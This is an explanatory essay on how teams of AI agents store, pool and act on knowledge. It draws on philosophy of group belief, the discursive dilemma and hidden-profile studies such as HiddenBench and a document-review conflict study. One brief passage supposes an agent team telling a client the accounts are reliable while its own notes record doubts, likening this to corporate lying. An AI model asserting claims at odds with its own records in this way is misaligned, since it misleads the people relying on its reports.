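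This can happen if the agent tries each of the others once and then always picks the one with the higher average. The better one has a 40 percent chance of getting its first question wrong, and the worse one has a 50 percent chance of getting its first question right, so both happen in a fifth of all runs. The better one's average is then zero, and the other's can never fall that low, so the agent never goes back. The standard remedy is to add a bonus to the score of whichever has had fewer tries. In more realistic tests, Choi and colleagues found that software with such a rule improved results, while prompting the agents to explore often did worse than choosing at random. This suggests that ordinary software should correct the directory.

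*CADMAS-CTX* (2026) estimates an agent's skill from both its self-reports and its results. A self-report counts only as much as a few observed tasks, so results soon outweigh it. Suppose an agent claims to be right 90 percent of the time and then succeeds at 4 tasks out of 10. If its claim has the weight of two tasks, the estimate is (1.8 + 4) ÷ 12, or 48 percent. Each agent keeps its own estimates of the others, so two agents can disagree about who is good at what, as people can.

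| System | Do members differ? | Is there a directory? | Do members use it? | Do results correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' pool | In experience, until they share it | An index of records | To fetch records | Partly, since only successes enter |
| LLMA-Mem | Yes, with private memory | Profiles and team patterns | To assign tasks, with unknown effect | Yes |
| Σ-Mem | Yes, in skill | Reliability on each kind of question | To choose whose answer to trust | Yes, if someone marks the answers |
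| CoThinker | Only in style of thinking | A manager rewrites it each round | They read it but can't ask each other | No |

### How agent teams differ from human teams

Σ-Mem comes closest to meeting the conditions, but it uses three different models, whose differences in skill can be recorded. Many teams run on copies of one model, which have the same skills but different tools and have read different things. A record of who is good at what is of little use to these teams. They need a record of which agent has read what, and none of the four systems keeps one.

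This kind of directory should be easier to keep for agents than for people. *Hivemind* (2026) argues that human directories fail mainly because people stop updating them when they get busy. Software can log every file an agent opens, so nobody needs to ask or guess from a job title. But the log has a limit that the human deal team would recognize. It shows that worker 2 opened the loan file, but not whether worker 2 reached the page on revenue or still has that page in its context.

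Software can give one agent another's transcript or notes in seconds, which is close to copying a memory. Agents therefore divide up knowledge for a different reason than people do, which is that reading copied text uses up room in the second agent's context. Copying can also spread a mistake as easily as a fact.

An agent loses its context as soon as its session ends, and a new session may begin under the same name with the same instructions. The directory still lists worker 2 under "loan file", and worker 2 still answers messages, but it has never seen the file. The loss is hard to notice from its replies, because its weights hold general knowledge of loans and it can write fluently about them. When a person leaves a team, they usually give notice and their colleagues can see that they are gone. But the loss is easier to repair in an agent team, because software can reload the old transcript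 or have the new worker read the file again.

A record of an agent's skills stays accurate after a reset, since the weights don't change, but it goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model. Copies of one model also share their skills, so a test of worker 1 is almost as good a test of worker 3. It therefore makes sense to record skills by model and what each agent has read by session, whereas a human team can record both under each person's name.

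### Ten copies with the same file

Suppose the firm runs ten copies of one model, and each copy reads the same annual report. A developer gives each copy a title, such as accountant or lawyer, and lists the titles in a directory.

This team has a directory of who knows what, but its agents don't have different knowledge to list. Whichever agent the lead asks, the answer comes from the same report and the same weights. A second opinion may catch a slip, because a model's output varies from run to run, but it can't supply a fact that the report leaves out, and the copies are likely to share many of their mistakes. The theory predicts that the directory will bring no benefit and will take up room in every agent's context. CoThinker's mixed results are consistent with this but are only weak evidence for it. The directory could also mislead the team's users, who may see a lawyer listed and assume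 that somebody has read the loan file.

The titles could still lead members to hold different information after they have all read the same report. An agent told to read as a lawyer may take notes on pending lawsuits, while the accountant takes notes on how the company counts its sales. Once the software has cleared the report from their contexts and left only the notes, each agent has information the other lacks, and a directory becomes useful.

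### Ten copies with different files

Now suppose each copy reads a different file of about 150,000 tokens. The files total 1.5 million tokens, too many to fit in a one-million-token context. Software builds the directory from its log of which agent opened which file. Any agent can message any other, and each new document goes to the agent that has the file it belongs to. For example, the amended loan agreement goes to agent 7, which has read the original.

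This team meets the conditions on difference, directory and use within minutes, while people tend to need weeks of shared work. It meets the last condition if the software deletes an agent's directory entry when the agent's context is reset or compacted, and flags the entry when the agent's answers prove wrong. As in a human team, the members now depend on the directory. If it wrongly lists the loan file under agent 6, the lead may get a confident but useless answer. The directory also doesn't help anyone recognize that a question needs two files.

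One objection is that agent 7 is only a convenient way to consult a document, since the lead could open the loan file itself. During the session, though, asking agent 7 takes a short message, while reading the file takes 150,000 tokens. Agent 7 is still easier to replace than a human specialist. A lawyer has judgment and experience that are not in the loan file, but agent 7 has the same general abilities as the other nine agents, so any of them could replace it by reading what it read. The team would lose only what agent 7 had worked out, or learned from someone at the bank, and never written down.

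Advice drawn from human teams, such as keeping a team together, can therefore mislead a manager of AI agents. Human groups that trained together built better radios, and groups that lost a member did worse when they kept their old habits. But after a reset, copies of one model retain nothing from working together except what the agents or the software saved. The firm would do better to make sure that agent 7 writes down what the bank said, that the directory matches each agent's current context, and that the lead asks agent 7 about revenue before writing the advice.

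## What it means for a group to believe something

With a good directory, the lead in the company case would have known to ask worker 2 about revenue. The lead did not ask, and it is unclear what the team believed when it gave its advice. People often attribute beliefs to groups, as when a newspaper reports that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates should stay low. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true.

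Perhaps groups don't literally believe anything, and saying that they do is only a figure of speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives two reasons why philosophers who work on the subject have not found this view appealing. The first is that people hold companies responsible for what they do on purpose, which seems to require that companies literally have intentions and beliefs. The second is that attributing beliefs to groups helps to predict what they will do. The second reason is not conclusive, because false theories sometimes predict well.

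### Counting what the members believe

On the summative view, a group believes something if all or most of its members believe it. The view is attractive because it allows statements about group belief to be true without supposing that groups have minds, and because it fits much ordinary talk. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), a philosophical essay on group belief, gives the example that Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was dishonest. That statement just summarizes what most Russians thought.

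The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that a group does not believe something just because most of its members do. Everyone in a philosophy department might think that eating meat is immoral but hide that view for fear of what colleagues would say. It would be odd to say that the department believes it. A stricter version of the summative view therefore also requires all members to know that most of them agree.

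Gilbert replied by imagining a company that sets up one committee on its dress code and another on its phone system, and happens to appoint the same people to both. They all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that they agree. The dress code committee may well believe this, but the phone committee has no view on clothes. Counting members' beliefs can't distinguish the two committees, because their members are the same.

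### Agreeing to let a view stand

Gilbert proposed her own account, the joint acceptance account, in *Modelling collective belief* (1987). A group believes something under this account if its members have openly expressed their willingness to accept it together, and all know that they have. The members need not believe it themselves.

In *Group belief*, an article for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects the account but explains its appeal with an example. A philosophy department has one place left for a graduate student. After hours of discussion, its members agree that Jane Smith is the most qualified candidate. Privately, each thinks only that she is the one the administration is most likely to approve. The department then recommends her, defends her to administrators and works hard to recruit her. The simplest explanation is that the department believes she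 is the most qualified candidate, although none of its members does.

Lackey objects that groups also lie. In her lightly fictionalized version of a real case, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they agree to make the opposite the company's official position, and the company advertises it. On the joint acceptance account, the company believes its own advertisements, so it is not lying.

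Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, argues that this objection is not decisive. A defender might say that the directors agreed only on what to tell the public, not on what to treat as true among themselves. This reply would work for a board that quietly saved money for lawsuits, but it works less well for Lackey's version, in which the directors also act and plan in line with the official position.

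Lackey also objects that joint acceptance depends too much on circumstances. Suppose most members of a group expect the horse Cisco to win a race and the rest expect Whiskey to win. With no time to argue, they settle on Jasper, everyone's second choice. With another hour, the majority would have persuaded the others to back Cisco. Lackey thinks a belief should not depend on a deadline, but *Believing is said of groups in many ways* points out that individual people's beliefs often depend on deadlines too.

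### Majorities that contradict each other

A group can also vote. Suppose three agents advise a firm on whether to buy a company. They all accept that the firm should buy it if and only if the accounts are reliable and the debt can be repaid.

| | The accounts are reliable | The debt can be repaid | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
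| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for buying while a majority rejects the purchase, because the majorities are made up of different agents. Agents 1 and 2 trust the accounts, agents 1 and 3 think the debt can be repaid, and only agent 1 accepts both claims. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges, where a majority may find that a contract was valid, a majority that the defendant broke it, and a majority that the defendant is not liable. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma.

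A different voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, considered every procedure that turns the yes-or-no judgments of two or more members into judgments of the group. The claims include at least two that are independent of each other, the claim that both are true, and its denial. List and Pettit set three conditions on the procedure:

- **Universal domain:** it works for any combination of judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
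- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member made which set of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

They also required the group's judgments to be rational in the same sense as the members'. The group must accept each claim or its denial (completeness), never accept both (consistency), and accept whatever follows logically from the claims it accepts (deductive closure). They proved that no procedure can meet all of their requirements.

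The votes in the table show why for a team of three. Two agents accept "the accounts are reliable", two accept "the debt can be repaid", and two accept "these are not both true". Anonymity means it does not matter which two agents support a claim, and systematicity means it does not matter which claim they support. So the team must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it rejects "these are not both true", so completeness requires it to accept that the accounts are reliable and the debt can be repaid. It must then accept that the accounts are reliable, which it has already rejected.

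### Ways around the result

A team can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. In premise-based voting, the agents vote on the accounts and the debt, and software works out the conclusion, which in the example is to buy. This gives up systematicity, because the agents' votes on buying no longer count. In conclusion-based voting, the agents vote only on whether to buy, and the firm does not buy. This gives up completeness, because the team has no collective view on the accounts or the debt. The same three agents, with the same opinions, would give opposite advice depending on which rule a developer chose.

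Premise-based voting also requires agreement on which claims are the premises. An agent confident that the purchase is a bad idea could treat that as a reason to doubt the claims about the accounts or the debt. List and Pettit find nothing in the claims that determines which should be premises and which should be the conclusion.

A team can instead give up anonymity by letting one member decide, as agent teams with a lead already do. The lead's advice can be as consistent as the lead itself, but the workers' judgments affect it only as far as the lead takes them into account.

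Another way to keep the group's judgments from conflicting is to require a larger majority. If the members vote on *k* claims, counting a claim and its denial as one, each judgment needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of them. The example has three claims, so each needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which in a team of three means all of them. No claim in the table gets that, so the team would have no view on any of them.

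Ordinary majority voting avoids contradictions if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, for every claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can't be lined up this way. Discussion might bring a team's members closer to such an ordering, but it is not guaranteed to.

The dilemma can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. An agent team with a memory store could do something similar. It votes on Monday that the accounts are reliable, on Tuesday that the debt can be repaid, and on Wednesday against buying, and it saves each result. Each entry records its vote correctly, and no agent has contradicted itself, but a new agent that reads the store will find advice that conflicts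 with the reasons for it.

Philip Pettit explains group belief in terms of premise-based voting. On his view, a group believes whatever follows from the premises that most of its decision-makers accept. The impossibility result is a good argument for this kind of view, because a group that has to justify its decisions needs consistent judgments, and adopting the majority opinion on each claim does not always produce them.

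Lackey's counterexample is a tobacco company with three directors. One believes that smoking causes lung cancer but not emphysema or heart disease, another believes that it causes only emphysema, and the third only heart disease. All three therefore believe that smoking is unsafe. But for each disease, a majority denies that smoking causes it, so on Pettit's account the company believes that smoking is safe.

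*Believing is said of groups in many ways* raises a different objection, that yes-or-no judgments leave out how confident people are. Suppose the three people sit on a health committee instead, and each accepts a claim only if more than 95 percent sure of it. Each is 99 percent sure that smoking does not cause two of the diseases and 93 percent sure about the third, which is a different disease for each person. On average, they are 97 percent sure about each disease. If the three risks are independent, the committee should be about 91 percent sure that smoking causes none of the diseases, which is below the threshold. On Pettit's account, the committee still believes that smoking is safe. A team of agents that saves only its votes would also lose the record of how confident its members were.

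### Decision-makers and their reasons

Lackey's account in *The Epistemology of Groups* has two conditions for a group to believe a claim. First, a significant percentage of the group's operative members, those with the authority to decide on the subject, must believe the claim. Second, their reasons for believing it must not seriously conflict when combined.

The first condition covers cases where a group lies. The directors of Philip Morris believe that smoking is dangerous, so the company believes it too and is lying when it denies the danger.

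The condition about reasons deals with superficial agreement. Suppose half the scientists in a field prefer one theory because they think it is simpler, and that simplicity matters most. The other half think it is less simple but explains more, and that explanation matters most. They all accept the theory, but news that it is simpler and explains less than anyone thought would strengthen the first half's reasons for accepting it and weaken the second half's. Lackey concludes that the field does not believe the theory. One objection is that the field may hire, teach and fund research as if the theory were true, and a belief held by the field would explain why.

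*Believing is said of groups in many ways* presents a more awkward case for Lackey, also involving a lie. A tobacco company has eleven directors, who all believe that tobacco causes cancer. Six correctly remember reading that chemical A is to blame and that tobacco contains no chemical B. The other five misremember, blaming B and believing that tobacco contains no A. The company then announces that tobacco does not cause cancer. It is surely lying, but Lackey's account implies that it has no belief to lie about, because the directors' reasons conflict.

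### Beliefs held by people and records together

Unlike the accounts so far, which start from what members think or agree to, functional views start from what a belief does, such as guiding action. On such a view, a university that pays women less and promotes them less often might believe that their work is worth less, even if hardly anyone who works there thinks so. The belief would lie in the university's rules and habits as well as in its staff.

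Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, apply this approach to memory. They argue that any memory has to store information from experience, make it available later and help in dealing with similar situations. None of this requires the information to be in one head, and groups with transactive memory do all of it. Tollefsen, Dale and Paxton (2013) also treat transactive memory as a possible case of group cognition, and argue that the idea is useful for explaining how small groups behave. The best argument for functional views is that if a process would count as remembering when it happens inside one person, it seems arbitrary to deny that it is remembering when several people and their notes carry it out.

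In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig replies that this reasoning is invalid. If one person lifts a piano alone, that person is the lifter. When several people lift it together, each of them helps, but it does not follow that the group is another lifter besides its members. In the same way, a group can solve a problem or remember how to build a radio without having a mind of its own.

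People who follow each other's tracks across a lawn can wear a network of paths that is close to the shortest possible. Theiner and colleagues call this solving a problem. Ludwig replies that the walkers only behave as if they were solving a problem, because nobody was trying to solve one.

Ludwig argues that existing examples fail to show a group mind, not that one is impossible. The objection therefore does not refute the weaker claim that people and records together can store information and use it later. That claim is enough for most practical questions about a team of agents.

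### What each account gives for revenue

Some added details make it easier to apply the accounts to the company case. An agent here holds a figure if it would give that figure when asked. Worker 1 holds $48m and reports it to the lead. Worker 2 holds $41m but leaves it out of its report. Worker 3 finds $41m in a letter from the bank and writes it in the shared store, which the lead doesn't open. The lead holds $48m and puts it in the advice.

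| Account | What the team believes about revenue |
|---|---|
| Summative | Nothing, since two agents hold each figure |
| Joint acceptance | Nothing, since the agents never agreed on a figure |
| Aggregation | $41m if the three workers vote, $48m if the rule is that the lead decides |
| Lackey's | $48m if only the lead has authority to decide |
| Functional | $48m while the lead's advice guides the purchase, $41m in a later session that relies on the store |

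Small additions to the case could change some of these answers. If the workers had openly agreed to let the lead's figure stand for the team, the joint acceptance account would give $48m. If all four agents had authority, half of the operative members would hold each figure. Lackey asks for a "significant percentage" without giving a number, so the team might believe both figures. A developer could settle these points by writing rules about who decides, but many teams have no such rules.

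Even if an account of group belief implies that the team believed the $48m figure, the team may not have been justified in believing it. Brown explains in *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence* that Lackey sets a higher standard for justified belief, which considers all the evidence that members have or should have had. Worker 2's $41m figure would therefore count against the belief, even though the lead never saw it.

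Under each of these accounts, the team does not believe that its sources disagree. The disagreement follows from the agents' combined knowledge, so it is distributed knowledge, but no agent has worked it out and it does not appear in the store or the advice.

### The definition engineers use

Engineers can avoid much of this dispute by choosing a narrower meaning. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a belief as an evidence-based commitment that a system stores, updates, looks up and allows to influence its later actions. They say they are not claiming that language models have beliefs like people's. Their proposed system for auditing belief changes stores each belief as a record with five parts: its strength, its uncertainty, its supporting evidence, the reliability of its source and how easily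 someone could manipulate it.

This definition doesn't assume a mind, since even a warehouse database can meet it. Suppose the database lists 40 boxes of paper, with the date of the last count and the name of the person who did it. Every night a program reads the number and orders more paper if it is below 50. The entry meets the definition because it rests on evidence, changes after each count and guides what the program does.

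The definition therefore doesn't assume that models have beliefs. Even Ludwig could accept it, since he distinguishes between carrying information and representing something as true. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age but don't represent anything as true.

The word "belief" can still mislead people who read the audit. Someone who believes that revenue is $48m will usually be surprised to hear $41m and want to know why. But software with $48m on record can also store $41m without comparing the two, and both figures can then stay there for months.

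The definition also leaves out influences that nobody has written down as claims. For example, training might lead every copy of a model to trust annual reports over loan files, which would affect the advice. The definition also combines being stored with influencing action, although the company case shows that one can occur without the other. Worker 3's $41m figure is in the shared store but has influenced nothing, while the $48m figure shaped the advice but is only in contexts and messages, which may not outlast the session.

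### Stored, asserted and acted on

It is clearer to ask separately what a team has stored, what it has asserted and what it has acted on.

A claim is stored if some agent or program in the team can still read it, whether in a context, a saved message or a memory store. Its location matters because only worker 2 can read a figure in worker 2's context.

An asserted claim is one that an agent presents as true to another agent or to someone outside the team. Worker 1 asserted the $48m figure to the lead, and the lead asserted it to the firm.

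An acted-on claim is one that affected a decision. The test is to change only the claim and see whether the decision changes. If the lead would have recommended the same purchase at the same price with a revenue figure of $41m instead of $48m, it asserted the $48m figure without acting on it. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so a fair test would repeat both versions several times.

Any of these can occur without the others. Worker 3's $41m is stored, but no agent has asserted it or acted on it. A habit of trusting annual reports can affect decisions even if no agent has stated or saved it. A team might tell a client that the accounts are reliable while its notes list doubts about them and its recommended price includes a discount for the risk. This resembles the tobacco company's lie, though whether it is a lie depends on whether agents can intend to deceive. Anyone who can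 see the notes and the calculation can find the mismatch without answering that question.

*Believing is said of groups in many ways* argues that the right concept of group belief depends on what people want to do about the belief. If most of a company's directors believed what the company denied, a fine makes sense because shareholders will put pressure on the board. If the belief came from the company's procedures, changing those procedures makes more sense. Remedies for a team of agents also vary in what they can fix. Someone can edit a false entry in the store and send the client a correction, but if the firm has already bought the company at a price based on $48m, neither step will get the firm's money back.

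## Separate memories: facts the team holds but nobody combines

No agent in the company case noticed that the documents disagreed about revenue, although the workers together knew enough to detect it. When each agent's memory is private, a team can miss a disagreement like this even if every agent reads its own document correctly.

### What the workers know together

Logicians have an exact definition of what a group knows in this sense. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, defines knowledge using possible worlds, which are ways things could be. An agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every world that the agent's information leaves possible. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim is true in every world that the members' combined information leaves possible. If *W*₁ is the set of worlds possible for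 worker 1 and *W*₂ is the set possible for worker 2, the two workers have distributed knowledge of a claim if it is true in every world in the overlap, *W*₁ ∩ *W*₂.

To keep the example small, suppose each document could give either $48m or $41m. There are then four possible worlds.

| Annual report | Loan file | Possible for worker 1? | Possible for worker 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48m | $48m | Yes | No |
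| $48m | $41m | Yes | Yes |
| $41m | $41m | No | Yes |
| $41m | $48m | No | No |

Worker 1 has read only the annual report, so it can't rule out that the loan file also gives $48m. Worker 2 can't rule out that the annual report also gives $41m. Only the second row fits what both workers have read, and in that row the documents disagree. The workers therefore have distributed knowledge of the disagreement, although neither knows about it.

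If the lead found out and wrote to each worker separately, everyone would know that the documents disagree. But worker 1 would not know that worker 2 had heard, and might spend time telling it. For the disagreement to be common knowledge, everyone must also know that everyone knows it, know that everyone knows that, and so on without end. An announcement in a channel where all the agents can see each other reading comes close to this.

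The workers' distributed knowledge is about what the documents contain, not what revenue was. Knowledge has to be true, so the real world always remains possible however much knowledge the team pools. But beliefs can be false, so pooling them can rule out every world. If worker 1 believes that revenue for a given year was $48m and worker 2 believes it was $41m, no world fits both beliefs. Every claim is then true in all the remaining worlds, because there are none, and the team could conclude anything. Pooling claims that include their source, such as "the annual report gives $48m", is safer because these can all be true together.

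The definition also assumes that agents reason perfectly. It counts an agent with both figures in its context as knowing that they differ, but a real agent may not notice.

### Hidden profiles in human groups

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before anyone built teams of AI agents. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed that groups often fail to pool what their members know because of what they choose to discuss. Their experiments led to a type of task called a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone holds favor a wrong option and members can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts.

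Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates. Candidate A has four strengths and candidate B has three. Everyone knows all of B's strengths and one of A's, and each person also knows one more of A's strengths that the others don't. Each person sees two strengths for A and three for B, so B looks better to all three. If they listed everything they knew, A would win by four to three. When Stasser and Titus gave every member all the information, groups chose the better candidate 83 percent of the time.

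According to *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups in these experiments discussed information that every member had far more than information that only one member had. These groups also found the right answer less often than groups in which every member had all the facts. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of a group's decision depended on how much unshared information it discussed, not on how much shared information.

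Getting more facts into the discussion may not lead a team to a better decision. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups had an AI facilitator, which had none of the 30 facts about the cities but prompted quiet members to speak. These groups mentioned about three more facts than groups without a facilitator. Yet 23 percent of them chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups had simply counted the good and bad points they mentioned, about 60 percent in both conditions would have chosen the best city. Many groups had heard enough to identify it but still chose the city that had looked best at the start.

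### How AI agents do on the same kind of task

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for AI agents. In one, four agents choose between three destinations in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter. They also know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts suggest that the bridge will flood, which neither agent could work out alone. The other two agents have private facts about a supply truck heading for the tunnel and a fire blocking the truck, which together count against the tunnel. That leaves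 North Hill, which people can still reach by car.

Across 15 models, teams were right 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro teams did best, at 67.1 percent. Discussion made almost no difference for GPT-5 Nano teams. How well a model solved the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well its teams did.

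These rates don't measure how often ordinary teams fail, because the tasks were designed to mislead agents who have only some of the facts. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually got it right with all the facts and usually got it wrong with only their own. People also did worse when the facts were divided. On three of the tasks, their accuracy after discussion was 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts from the start. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3 and 73.3 percent, so dividing the facts reduced its agents' accuracy more.

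Li and colleagues tested whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. On 18 of the tasks, they had the software attach everything each agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they had them. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked less well, with accuracy reaching 46.7 percent on the three tasks where Li and colleagues tried it.

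Forced disclosure is practical here because each agent has only a short list of facts. Worker 2 could not paste a whole loan file into its report without losing the benefit of dividing the reading. A second remedy requires less disclosure: in two rounds of exchange, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 80.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 72.7 percent. The gains may be smaller on other tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Flash teams had scored 55.0 percent on the full set of 65 without any help.

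The request for a reason against the leading option probably matters, but disagreement for its own sake can raise or lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one GPT-4.1 agent in four to argue against the others, accuracy on the three tasks about doubled, to 49.2 percent. The same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

Larger teams also did worse. GPT-4.1 teams of three were right 51.4 percent of the time, teams of four 32.1 percent and teams of seven 2.3 percent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each team size had its own tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, and teams of six did better than teams of five. Still, adding agents to bring in more information may make a team less accurate.

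### Newer models and steered discussions

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 came out in 2025, so HiddenBench's results might no longer apply. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test on newer models, in which groups of four chose between two options in areas such as hiring and buying property. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on the other models were right only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Chance would give 50 percent, so with most of these models, groups usually ended the discussion by choosing the option that the shared facts wrongly favored. The problem has shrunk for the best model in the test, but a firm that uses cheaper models should still expect it.

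Babu and colleagues later tested 12 models on HiddenBench. When the agents simply took turns speaking, average accuracy was 26 percent, and even the largest model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, reached only 43.1 percent. They then added a controller, a program that steers the discussion without seeing the private facts or answering the question itself. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. From these reports and the transcript, the program estimates how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming more confident without new evidence.

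It then has an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, offer a new fact, or speak up after saying little. For the first two moves it calls on the agent whose views differ most from the group's, and for the other two it calls on the agent that has spoken least.

Average accuracy rose to 83 percent with a controller that followed simple fixed rules, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro got every task right. The team average was higher than the average of about 70 percent for single agents given all the facts, perhaps because smaller models do better when facts arrive a few at a time. Calling on quiet agents contributed most to the improvement. It is a crude substitute for a directory, since an agent that has said little probably still has facts to share.

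The method takes a lot of computing. Before choosing a move, the software tries every available one, has an agent write the message each would produce, and collects the whole team's reactions. It then keeps only one. The agents that took turns did not test moves in advance, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computing rather than from better choices about who should speak.

### Two figures in a data room

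An agent in a hidden profile is given its facts at the start. In most real work, agents first have to find the facts in long documents and then decide which to pass on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, using a setup much like the company case. In 11 tasks, agents reviewed a company's documents before a deal and wrote a report on anything worrying. The researchers changed a number in some places but not in others within each set of documents, planting 73 conflicts in all. The agents did not know about the conflicts.

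Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under each of three policies, with the same budget. Under the first, one agent did everything. Under the second, a lead could read documents itself, create workers, and give them overlapping assignments. Under the third, workers had to do all the reading, each with its own part of the documents, and the lead could see only what they passed on.

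| Share of conflicts where | One agent | Delegation optional | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The workers reported both figures | No workers | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| The lead or sole agent had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

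Teams that had to delegate read more but noticed fewer conflicts. Most of the loss came when workers wrote their reports. Between them, the workers had read both figures for 301 conflicts, but they reported both for only 106. A revenue figure of $41m looks normal to an agent that has never seen the conflicting $48m, so the agent has no reason to mention it in a short report.

If this explanation is right, a team should catch more conflicts when one worker reads both figures. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing a team that was required to delegate with a single agent on the same conflicts. The team flagged 34.2 percent of the conflicts when one worker had read both figures, but only 10.0 percent when the figures were split between workers. The single agent flagged 22.5 percent of the first group and 18.9 percent of the second. Those two rates are close, so the split conflicts were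 probably not much harder.

Once both figures had reached the lead, it was also more likely to flag a conflict if one contributor had supplied both. Leads flagged 72.2 percent of conflicts in that case, but 17.1 percent when the figures came from different contributors. A worker with both figures may have already pointed out the conflict, so the lead only had to repeat it. When the figures arrived in separate reports, the lead had to compare them itself.

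The evidence for the overall drop in detection, from 16.2 to 13.2 percent, is weaker than the evidence for the loss at the handoff. Detected conflicts fell from 71 to 58 out of 438 observations, which came from only 11 tasks. Both GPT models did worse when they had to delegate, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did slightly better. The policy also made several changes at once: it forced the lead to delegate, divided up the documents and denied the lead access to them.

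Optional delegation gave the best results for all three models, but probably for different reasons. Haiku created workers in every run, and those workers reported both figures for 37.0 percent of the conflicts. Its detection rate rose from 15.8 percent with a single agent to 30.1 percent with optional delegation. The GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers reported both figures for only one conflict in 146, so the GPT models' improvement must have come from something else.

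Putting everything in one context doesn't solve the problem either. The single agent read both figures for half of the conflicts but flagged only a third of that number. The definition of distributed knowledge assumes a perfect reasoner, and real agents fall well short of that.

Zhang and colleagues advise against dividing documents rigidly when the job is to cross-check them. In the company case, the firm could have one worker check both the annual report and the loan file for revenue, debt and the other figures that set the price. It could also let the lead open either document. A directory of who has read what would help less here, because the lead needs some sign of a conflict before it can choose the right question.

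### Agents that work for different people

All the workers in the company case serve one firm. When each agent serves a different person, it has less reason to pass on what it knows. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent to a single coordinator agent that served all the users. The coordinator did better in all four simulated settings.

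In one setting, patients with urgent problems call a clinic that is already full. The agents must give each of them a routine patient's appointment and then rebook the routine patient. In half of the scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent arrive over two to five calls, so different agents may hear different parts. In these scenarios, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded with 56.9 percent of patients, compared with 92.6 percent for the coordinator. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the teams reached 92.8 percent, nearly closing the gap. For Claude Opus 5, the gap was about the same either way, so scattered facts can't be the main reason its teams did worse than the coordinator.

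The Opus 5 teams seem to have failed for another reason. In 80 percent of their failures with patients whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents had combined the information but didn't act on it, often because they offered a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. In Claude Sonnet 5 teams, one agent ended up with all the facts in only 47 percent of such failures. Failing to combine facts and failing to act on them need different remedies, and a manager who sees only the missed appointments can't tell which happened.

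Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to finish the booking before ending the call, and to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller. The success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the coordinator's without these instructions, though clearer instructions might have helped a coordinator too.

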